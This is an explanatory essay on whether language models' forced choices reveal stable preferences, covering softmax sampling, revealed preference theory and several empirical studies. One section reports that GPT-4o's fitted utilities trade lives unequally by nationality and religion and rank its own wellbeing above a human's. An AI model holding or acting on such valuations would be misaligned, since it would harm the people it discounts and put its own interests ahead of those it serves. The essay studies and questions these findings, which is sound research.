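# Language model choices as prompt-conditioned probabilities or as revealed preferences

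## What does a language model's choice consist of, and what would make it a preference?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs. Researchers who want to know what a model values often describe two options, tell the model to choose one, and count the answers over many trials. Economists have long studied people's choices in much the same way to learn about their preferences.

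Whether the same inference works for a language model is disputed. The count of answers may be evidence of a ranking of outcomes that is stable across conversations, or only of how the model tends to continue this particular wording. Both readings are possible because of how the model produces an answer.

### From prompt to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings that recur often. A common word is usually a single token and a rare word several. The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts to answer: the question, any instructions that a developer has placed in front of it, and whatever came earlier in the conversation. From the prompt the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

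P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer picks. (Economists use the same formula for noisy human choice, with utilities where the logits stand, though that alone does not make a logit a utility.)

Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, "A" with a logit of 2 and "B" with a logit of 1. "A" has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Temperature changes how far ahead the leading token is, but not which token leads. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called "sampling"), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the top-scoring token every time. If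 an experimenter reports that a model "always" chose A at temperature zero, the probability of A at a temperature of 1 could therefore be 51% or 99%.

The logits result from training. Developers first pre-train the model, adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text by many authors. They then post-train it, adjusting the same numbers with example answers and rewards so that it follows instructions and answers in a certain manner. Developers don't need to write a ranking of outcomes into the program at either stage, but the procedure does not rule out that one has formed.

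An experimenter can measure a model's response distribution, P(answer | prompt), which is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer given one exact prompt and one sampling setting. Some developers expose token probabilities, which give the distribution directly for one-token answers. Otherwise, the experimenter sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers. If 80 of 100 samples answer "A", the standard error is four percentage points, so a fairly small experiment can detect a large effect but will miss a small one. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, two samples from the same prompt may follow different arguments to different conclusions, and the response distribution averages over all these arguments.

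Most experiments on model choices use a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options as answers, usually "A" or "B". This makes the answers easy to count, but it also has a drawback, which is clear only once we know what economists mean by a preference.

### Revealed preference

Economists once explained purchases by the pleasure that buyers expected from them. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and said social scientists should settle for the order in which people rank things. Paul Samuelson complained in the journal *Economica* that even the modern analysis of his day "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and drop all reference to mental states. Most economists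 did not go that far, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind. But economists kept the method of inferring a person's ranking from what that person takes when other things are available.

The method appeals to people who study language models because it does not require a mind. Philosophers who hold that preferences are states of mind generally think that machines, like plants and institutions, lack preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these philosophers can still accept that a machine's behaviour fits a ranking. A researcher who attributes preferences to a language model in the economist's sense needs only that fit.

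In this literature, a preference relation is a ranking that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her a swap for C, then for B, then for A. She now has the same stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

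Forced choice can make preferences look complete when they are not. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If a form gives her only two boxes, she will tick one, and her answer will look the same as that of someone with a firm opinion, at least until somebody asks her again. Likewise, when an experimenter allows a model to answer only "A" or "B", the resulting data are complete partly because of that restriction.

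Classical revealed preference theory also doesn't account for how often a chooser picks each option. On the simplest rule for inferring preference from choice, an option counts as at least as good as another if the chooser ever picks it when the other is available. If a model picks "A" in 99 of 100 samples and "B" in one, each option is at least as good as the other under this rule, so the model counts as indifferent between them. A fifty-fifty split gives the same result. Inferring a preference from an 80% choice rate therefore requires more than the classical theory.

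### Afriat's theorem and a shopper with ten dollars

The best-known test of whether a set of choices could have come from a preference relation concerns shopping. For example, an invented shopper spends exactly 10 dollars a day on juice and potato chips. On Monday, juice costs 2 dollars a box and chips cost 1 dollar a bag, and she buys four boxes and two bags. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and she buys two boxes and four bags.

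On Monday, however, Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8 dollars. She could have bought it and had money left over, but she bought Monday's basket, which reveals a strict preference for Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost 8 dollars, and she bought Tuesday's. Her choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other, and no ranking that places more above less can produce both purchases.

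The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such loops at any length. If a chain of purchases reveals the first basket to be at least as good as the second, the second as the third, and so on to the last, then the shopper must not have bought the last basket on a day when the first was strictly cheaper. Anyone who maximises a utility function (a number attached to each basket, higher for better) in which more is better will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, conversely, any finite record of purchases without such a loop fits some continuous and strictly increasing utility function. GARP is therefore the only consequence that utility maximisation has for such data, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. They also point out that without the assumption that more is better, any record is consistent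 with utility maximisation, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might have bought anything.

Afriat's index measures how badly a set of choices fails the test. It equals 1 when there are no violations and falls as the violations waste more money. The shopper above scores 0.8. On each day she spent 10 dollars when 8 would have bought a basket she preferred, judging by her choice on the other day, so she wasted a fifth of her money.

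On average, people choose more consistently than chance but not perfectly consistently. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave 31 second graders (age seven), 42 sixth graders (age eleven) and 55 undergraduates eleven lists of juice-and-chips bundles and asked them to circle their favorite on each. Each participant kept one of their picks, chosen at random. The second graders averaged 4.3 violations, the sixth graders 2.1 and the undergraduates 2.0, compared with more than 8 for simulated random choice. About a quarter of the second graders and over 60% of each older group made no violations.

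Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics faculty and graduate students as the adult benchmark in that experiment, but gave up on them because most picked extreme bundles they knew to be safe, to avoid embarrassing violations. Repeating the experiment on a language model raises the same problem. Its training text contains plenty of economics, so it could avoid violations because it has learned about the test, without having anything like a taste for juice.

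The order of the options also matters. Every list ran from the bundle with the most juice to the one with the least so that participants could find their way around quickly, which was reasonable for schoolchildren. But a participant who circled the top line of every page without reading it would have received a perfect score for consistency and appeared to prefer juice. GARP cannot distinguish a ranking of bundles from a habit of picking the first option unless the experimenter varies the order.

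### What the theory takes for granted

The top-line circler passes because the axioms apply only after someone has decided whose choices these are and what the options were. The Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* start by assuming that the decision-maker maximises some set of preferences, and then use the choices to learn something about those preferences. A test such as GARP can catch some cases in which that assumption is false, but it relies on further assumptions that are usually too obvious to state for human shoppers.

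One of these is that the data come from a single chooser. If the purchases of two people with different tastes are pooled, the record may well contain loops even if each person is consistent. With a language model, the prompt can change who seems to be answering. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with Afriat's theorem on machine-generated budget problems, and recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions because it is not clear that answers in different roles should agree. That seems right as a method, but a pass then applies only to that role, and the model's answers in another role may fit a different utility function or none.

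Economists also have to assume that people's tastes don't change. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that if preferences change between purchases, choices made at different times cannot test rationality, so they gave participants all eleven lists in one sitting. This assumption is easier to meet with language models than with people, because an experimenter can ask the same fixed program a thousand questions, each in a fresh conversation, with no hunger or boredom in between. Within a single conversation the advantage disappears, because earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones.

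Most of the trouble comes from assuming that options can be identified independently of how they are described. For example, fifty dollars is assumed to be the same option whether it appears on the first line or the second. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) states that, for choice to be rational, a preference between options should not reverse when the frame changes. Here, a frame is any feature of a prompt that leaves the options unchanged, such as wording, order or labels.

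Deciding whether the options are unchanged takes some judgement. A polite dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Adding a third option should not by itself make her choose an apple she would otherwise refuse, but here it also changes the act from taking the last piece of fruit to taking one of two. Some rewordings of a prompt may change an option in a similar way, such as replacing "donate" with "give away". It is very hard to argue that swapping the order of two sums of money does so.

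In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman report that people obey the requirement when its application is transparent and often violate it otherwise. They conclude that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. Hardly anyone infers from framing effects that people have no preferences, so a framing effect in a language model doesn't by itself show that the model has none. But when two descriptions of one problem produce opposite choices, we still have to decide which choice revealed the preference, and the axioms don't help with that.

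One can test whether a model's choices depend on how the options are described. Andrews observes that a model may answer the same formal problem differently when the words or their order change. He proposes writing several descriptions of each problem and counting any inconsistency between the model's answers as a violation. The experiment with the schoolchildren held the layout fixed instead of testing whether it mattered.

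### Two interpretations, and an invented example

Under the preference interpretation, a model's choices reveal a ranking of outcomes that holds across prompts. Under the response-distribution interpretation, the choices show only how answers depend on prompts, until someone has shown that they are invariant across prompts. Both interpretations are compatible with the account above of logits and sampling. A model answering "A" on one occasion and "B" on the next does not favour either, since a chooser with a firm ranking may still make random slips.

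The preference and response-distribution interpretations differ on what should happen when only the wording of a prompt changes. If the preference interpretation is correct, the model's ranking of the options should stay the same, though the percentages may shift somewhat. A moderate defender can grant that a model favors an option more when it is listed first (position bias), but then needs some way to separate that effect from the underlying ranking. On the response-distribution interpretation, the percentages may change or not, and each figure describes only the prompt that produced it. This interpretation is less a rival theory than a rule that anyone who claims the model has a preference must show it. Stable answers across many rewordings would do so for the choices in question.

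In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, an experimenter offers a model either a sure 50 dollars or a 50% chance of 120 dollars, and asks it to answer "A" or "B". The model picks the sure 50 dollars 80% of the time when that option comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

A researcher who used only the first layout would report that the model is cautious, because it takes a sure 50 dollars over a gamble worth 60 dollars on average. A researcher who used only the second would report a slight taste for risk. Both would have counted the model's choices correctly, so it is unclear what, if anything, the model prefers.

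## What is the best evidence that models have preferences?

In its strongest form, the preference interpretation is that a single ranking of outcomes predicts most of a model's answers, including many that were not used to estimate the ranking. If this holds across hundreds of unrelated outcomes, and the predictions are better for more capable models, then the ranking explains something about the answers that a list of prompts and percentages does not.

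### A hundred points to spend

The early evidence came from the shopping test. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at varying prices. They told it to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions "that you like most". Each pair of goods was either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. For each pair, the researchers ran 100 sets of 25 decisions at a temperature of zero. They also had 347 people from a representative US sample make the same kinds of decisions.

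Depending on the goods, between 81 and 95 of the model's 100 sets of choices contained no violation of GARP. Luck can't explain this, because 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated it. The model's average score on Afriat's index, where 1 means no violations, was also higher than the human average for all four pairs of goods.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, prices reworded | GPT-3.5-Turbo, eleven fixed options |
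|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The last two columns show the results when Chen and colleagues changed the presentation. In one variation, they wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which leaves the same bundles affordable. In the other, the model picked one of eleven bundles from the budget line instead of naming its own amounts. People also became less consistent, but the model's scores fell further. With the reworded prices, it almost stopped responding to prices for the risky assets, and when it divided money with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive.

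Chen and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the midpoint when the price format is unfamiliar because even splits are so common in text about dividing things. When given a list of options, it tends to pick the first or last. If they are right, the model had a different default for each format, and only one of those defaults produced choices that resembled a shopper's.

Even the model's consistent answers are odd if we read them as tastes. The researchers fitted a utility function for each pair of goods, with a weight on one good and a number for how quickly extra units lose value. The model's weights were all within 0.012 of one half, while people's ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. The model's second number was also always close to one half, so a single formula (add the square roots of the two amounts) roughly describes its choices about gambles, waiting, strangers and food. A rule that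 responds to prices but ignores what is on sale would produce the same pattern and pass GARP perfectly.

### From one question to 500 utilities

A much larger experiment provides better evidence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed the model two at a time, labelled "Option A" and "Option B", told it that the options described observations about the state of the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could respond only with "A" or "B".

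For each pair of outcomes, the researchers drew 20 answers, usually at a temperature of 1. Ten came from a prompt that listed one outcome first, and ten from a prompt that listed the other first. They then pooled the two sets. If a model picks an outcome at rate p₁ when it is listed first and p₂ when it is listed second, the analysis uses (p₁ + p₂) / 2. The model in the invented example, with rates of 80% and 45% for the sure 50 dollars, would be recorded as 62.5%, the same as a model that took it 62.5% of the time in either position.

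Only this step averages over different prompts before any utility is fitted. The researchers also varied wording, language and labels, but they did so in separate runs and fitted utilities separately for each one.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random set of comparisons in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches, favoring outcomes that had similar provisional utilities and few comparisons so far. They stopped at 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total.

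The statistical model they fitted is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve every time the question comes up. Outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

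where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model picks x 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, the figure is 76%.

Each outcome has its own score and variance, so the fit has 1,000 adjustable numbers for 500 outcomes. If an outcome has a large variance, the language model answers inconsistently in nearly every comparison that includes it. Mazeika and colleagues call this a random utility model, a term that can mean any probability distribution over complete rankings. Theirs is a narrower kind, called an independent-noise model, in which each outcome has a fixed score plus random error that is independent across outcomes.

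The formula gives x more than a 50% chance of being chosen over y whenever μ(x) is larger than μ(y), whatever the variances. The predicted majority choices therefore form a single ranking for any setting of the 1,000 numbers. The formula would fit badly if a model often chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, so a good fit is evidence that such cycles are uncommon.

### How well one ranking does

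The researchers tested the fit on randomly selected pairs that they had kept out of it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, the fitted utilities identified the more frequently chosen outcome in 92.0% of cases. For a simulated respondent who answered "A" or "B" at random, they managed 50.3%. GPT-4o was also decisive: on average, it gave 90.3% of its answers to the favored outcome of a pair. (The random respondent scored 58.7% on this measure, because twenty coin flips rarely split evenly.)

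Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, were also rare. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often this would happen. They write that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models, although the logarithm they give for GPT-4o corresponds to about 2.5%. The rate for the random respondent is about 33%.

More capable models gave more coherent results. Across 23 models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were also more decisive (0.87) and had fewer cycles (−0.79). These correlations would be hard to explain if the coherence came only from the fitting method.

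The expected utility test is, to my mind's eye of a sceptic, the hardest of these results to dismiss.

A ranking gives only the order of outcomes, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same ranking as 1, 2 and 300. The Thurstonian fit also estimates the distances between outcomes. If the variances are equal, an outcome chosen over another 95% of the time must be further ahead of it than one chosen 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the comparisons, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility for each lottery from the model's choices. They then compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller for models with higher exam scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own, as with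 the winner of a future election. The fitting procedure does not force a lottery's utility to match the weighted average of its prizes.

Two further results suggest that the utilities are more than a summary of "A" and "B" answers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity while it reads a single outcome, to predict that outcome's utility. The probe did little better than chance on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but on a 70-billion-parameter one it came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to choices. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and report that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, and the open questions are still hypothetical.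 Testing whether the utilities affect how hard a model works at a task would require a different experiment.

The 92% figure also calls for some caution. It measures only how often the fit correctly predicts which option in a pair is preferred, and randomly selected pairs include many easy ones. Almost any respondent would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, for example. A single ranking could also fit well even if the choices came from a mixture of several similar rankings, and ruling that out takes tests designed for the purpose.

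The separate runs with varied prompts test the preference interpretation most directly. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos and odd capitals, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long passages of software code. The mean utilities from these runs correlated strongly. This is evidence of invariance, and it supports the preference interpretation more than the averaging over order does. But when outcomes range from catastrophes to coffee mugs, two sets of utilities can correlate strongly and still order many close pairs differently. The share of pairs that reverse when the wording changes would be more informative.

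### The price of a life

The best-known findings from the experiment concern exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, and a and b are constants for each good. They dropped goods whose utilities did not fit the curve well. To find an exchange rate between two goods, they worked out how many units of one have the same utility as a given number of units of the other. By this method, GPT-4o gives up roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also puts its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

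These exchange rates are much more fragile than the ranking they come from. If two goods have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With invented values of 0.5 for a and 1.15 for the difference in b, the rate is about 10 to 1. Raising or lowering that difference by 0.35 would double or halve the rate, and 0.35 is a small change when fitted utilities in this experiment run from about −3 to 3. Two wordings could therefore produce highly correlated utilities but very different exchange rates for a life.

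It is also unclear what GPT-4o was comparing. It was asked which state of the world it would prefer given two observations, not whom it would save. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts set no common baseline, so a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to hearing that it has. A model may also infer something about a country from news that people there have survived an illness. Its preference between two pieces of news therefore doesn't directly give the rate at which it would trade lives.

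The researchers add that GPT-4o may deny ranking one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright. On the preference interpretation, the pairwise answers could reflect its preferences more accurately than the denial, as an employer's hiring record may be better evidence than the employer's statements. But the pairwise answers would then have to predict GPT-4o's other decisions about lives. Without that evidence, they show only that its answers may differ depending on how it is asked.

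### Does a forced choice manufacture the answer?

A forced choice makes a language model answer A or B even when it has no preference between the outcomes, so critics can object that the experiment creates the preferences it measures. Mazeika and colleagues reply that their statistical model handles such answers correctly. A language model without a preference may answer at random or always choose the same letter. In both cases, each outcome is chosen 50% of the time when the two orders are pooled, and the Thurstonian fit treats this as indifference.

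When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 on offer it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both orders. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" only when the two options were close in value, and in such cases Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Across many models, combining answers from both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. The researchers take this as strong evidence that position bias is a learned way of expressing indifference.

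The example shows that a model can have both a position bias and a sensible ranking. But the bias may not reflect indifference, since a simple tendency to favor "A" would also decide close cases and be outweighed by large differences in value. Removing the bias would improve the fit under either explanation.

Pooling a model's choices across both orders of the options can hide a real preference. Suppose that a model with no position bias would choose a car over cash 73% of the time, which corresponds to a logit advantage of 1 for the car, and that being listed first adds 4 to an option's logit. The model then takes the car 99% of the time when it is listed first and 5% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference.

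Changing the sum slightly would help distinguish these cases. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers more money to less, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, either the bias outweighs a small preference or the model has no settled comparison between cars and sums in that range. The three sums in the published example are too far apart to distinguish these cases.

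The reply also works only for manufactured answers that cancel out when the options are swapped. A model with no view on trade policy might always pick the more cheerfully worded description. It would pick the same description in either order, so its choices would look like a firm preference. Because descriptions can be ranked by cheerfulness, the choices would also be transitive, and the fitted utilities would accurately predict choices between new pairs. Rewriting the gloomier description in a brighter tone would reveal the habit, but the published checks changed the outcome descriptions only through translation and surface changes such as typos.

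The reply answers the objection that forced choices make the data noisy, but forced choices could still produce systematic patterns that have little to do with the outcomes. Someone who holds the economist's thin view of preference could reasonably count a stable ranking of descriptions as a preference, but it would be a preference between descriptions rather than between the outcomes described.

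### Dividing money

Mazeika and colleagues list only models from 2024 or earlier, so their trend with capability is not direct evidence about the far stronger systems of 2026. The closest later test is in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026). It used different tasks and ten fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. Several were released in 2025, and some were trained to reason at length before they answer.

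The main task was a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A player who cares only about money would keep all of it, but most of the models split it close to evenly.

To describe this behavior, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If a player receives x and the other receives y, the player's utility is

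U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that a player with a β of 1 or more would be willing to give away all their money, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible.

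If a player divides 10 dollars and keeps x, where x is at least 5, the formula reduces to U = (1 − 2β)x + 10β. The player keeps everything if β is below one half, because utility then rises with x, and splits the money evenly if β is above one half. An even split in the simplest dictator game therefore shows only that β is at least one half. It can't be used to measure envy, because the player never ends up with less than the other person.

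Estimating the parameters more precisely requires varied games and a model of random error. Cook and colleagues used a random-utility framework to separate the parameters from the noise in the choices. Their estimates imply a stronger aversion to inequality than people usually show in experiments, and a stronger one than earlier work on language models found. That earlier work includes *LLM economicus?* (2024), which fitted envy and guilt parameters to the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing.

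The models stopped splitting evenly under some changes in how the task was presented. When the researchers described it as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources, the models tended to keep more. Switching from the first to the third person also changed the allocations systematically. Telling a model to adopt a persona had a weaker effect.

Someone who thinks models have preferences can fairly respond to the currency result that aversion to inequality is about other people, and a currency exchange may not involve another person. The options would then have changed, as they did for the dinner guest when a second piece of fruit appeared in the bowl. The effect of changing the grammatical person is harder to explain this way if the sums and recipients stay the same, although a model might reasonably choose differently for itself than on behalf of someone else.

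Cook and colleagues also changed choices without changing the prompt. They shifted the allocations towards higher payoffs for the model by using control vectors, which are learned patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its outputs in a chosen direction. This suggests that something inside the model affects these choices and that researchers can manipulate it. It doesn't count against the preference interpretation, since a drug that makes someone selfish doesn't show that their earlier generosity wasn't real.

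It is less certain what that something represents. Developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of, and an even split is an easy way to look fair. Cook and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning sometimes referred to well-known games and economics results. A model that recognises the dictator game may be reporting how decent people play it, much as the economics faculty in the juice-and-chips experiment chose bundles they knew to be safe.

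Cook and colleagues then tried a longer problem, in which a model looks for work and decides whether to accept each wage offer or wait for a better one. If the model's decisions are consistent, they imply a rate at which it discounts future income. The researchers could estimate such rates, but some of the models' decisions did not fit any consistent set of preferences, and attempts to steer the models worked less reliably than in the allocation games.

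## Is the model's output rule already a utility model?

To estimate utilities from choices, Mazeika and colleagues had to assume a shape for the random part of each choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that this assumption is unnecessary for a language model. When the model must answer with a single token, its output rule is exactly the conditional logit, a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972. The logits take the place of utilities, and anyone with access to the model's internal numbers can read them. Buchanan and Foster call this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor" in the slides for a conference talk, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026).

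If logits are utilities, every language model seems to have preferences by construction. The proof is correct, but it applies to only one prompt at a time. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens when the prompt changes.

### Softmax as noisy maximisation

In McFadden's model, a chooser attaches a utility to each option, adds a random shock to each, and takes the option with the highest total. For a language model this becomes

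U_i = z_i + T ε_i

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The shock ε_i is a separate random draw for each token from the standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below some value ε is exp(−exp(−ε)).

Suppose that token i draws ε. Another token j has a lower total if its own draw is below ε + (z_i − z_j)/T, and the Gumbel formula gives the chance of that. The draws are independent, so the chance that every other token falls short is the product of the separate chances. To get the overall probability of token i, we average this product over all the values ε could take. Substituting t = exp(−ε) leaves an easy integral:

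P(token i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((z_j − z_i)/T)

The sum includes token i, which contributes 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(z_i/T) gives the softmax formula. With logits of 2 for "A" and 1 for "B" and a temperature of 1, K for "A" is 1 + e⁻¹, or about 1.37, so "A" is chosen about 73% of the time, the same probability that softmax gives.

A program can even draw its tokens by adding Gumbel noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) describes this method, called the "Gumbel-max trick". Nobody could tell from the answers whether a program had used it or ordinary sampling.

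The equivalence is useful to researchers. An economist who studies people can't observe their utilities or their shocks, so she has to assume a distribution for the shocks. As *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) sets out, assuming independent Gumbel shocks gives the logit model, and assuming normally distributed shocks gives the probit model, the family that the Thurstonian fit belongs to. With a language model, the experimenter can record the logits directly, and the only randomness comes from the sampling rule she chose.

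The noisy maximiser is only one description of these probabilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes another, in which the chooser has no random tastes and maximises expected reward plus an extra term, which may represent a limited capacity to process information. If that term favours spreading probability over the options and has the right mathematical form, the result is again softmax. A softmax distribution therefore doesn't show that anything inside the model resembles a utility with added noise.

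### One prompt can fit any utilities

Take any set of probabilities that contains no zeros, and define the utility of each option as

z_i = T ln p_i

If we set z_i = T log p_i, then exp(z_i/T) equals p_i. The p's already add up to 1, so softmax returns the probabilities we started with. A weather forecast of 70% rain and 30% dry therefore fits the formula, with a higher utility for rain, even though the forecast gives no reason to think the forecaster wants rain.

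Economists have long known that a logit model can reproduce any pattern of choice if an option's utility may depend on which other options are on offer. The utility can then be set to the logarithm of the observed probability. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes this version, McFadden's "universal logit". The ordinary logit model rules out some patterns because it requires an option to keep the same utility whatever else is on the list.

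With a language model, the same freedom extends to everything in the prompt. In the invented experiment, the model chose the sure 50 dollars over the gamble 80% of the time when the sure option came first and 45% of the time when it came second. At a temperature of 1, this means the logit for the sure 50 dollars is 1.39 higher than the gamble's in the first prompt and 0.20 lower in the second. The probabilities in each prompt fit a random utility model exactly, but the two fits imply opposite preferences.

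Buchanan and Foster recognise this. They treat the axioms of choice as restrictions to test, and they note that within a single prompt the order of the logits is transitive automatically. To connect the logits to preferences they add an assumption:

z_i = κV_i + ζ

V_i is the value of the option that token i stands for, and κ converts value into logits. ζ can differ between prompts but is the same for every token in one prompt, so it cancels when we compare options. The assumption is needed because a logit belongs to the token "A", and "A" stands for a different option in every question. For the logits to reveal a preference, V has to depend only on the option and κ has to stay the same across prompts, and softmax doesn't guarantee either condition.

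### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested these restrictions on twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and five were private models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, which was by then two years old. Each question described two investment portfolios by expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), a measure of how widely returns vary. The model completed the phrase "I choose Option" with a letter. The researchers read the logits of the open-weight models directly and estimated most of the private models' probabilities from repeated samples.

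They scored each model on six tests:

- Completeness is the share of probability that the model puts on the letters in the menu. This is a much weaker requirement than completeness in the economist's sense, and a model that always answers "A" would score 1.
- Reflexivity asks what happens when both letters describe the same portfolio. A model that splits its answers evenly scores 1, and one that picks the same letter 99% of the time scores 0.02.
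- Monotonicity requires the model to favor a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity has its usual meaning, and the researchers checked it on sets of three portfolios, with a separate question for each pair.
- Continuity requires that as one portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the model's choice passes through a point of indifference.
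- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, requires that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The added portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for every model except the larger Llama, which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu. The other scores varied much more. The table also gives κ and each model's risk aversion, which the researchers estimated separately.

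| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Scale κ | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
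| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
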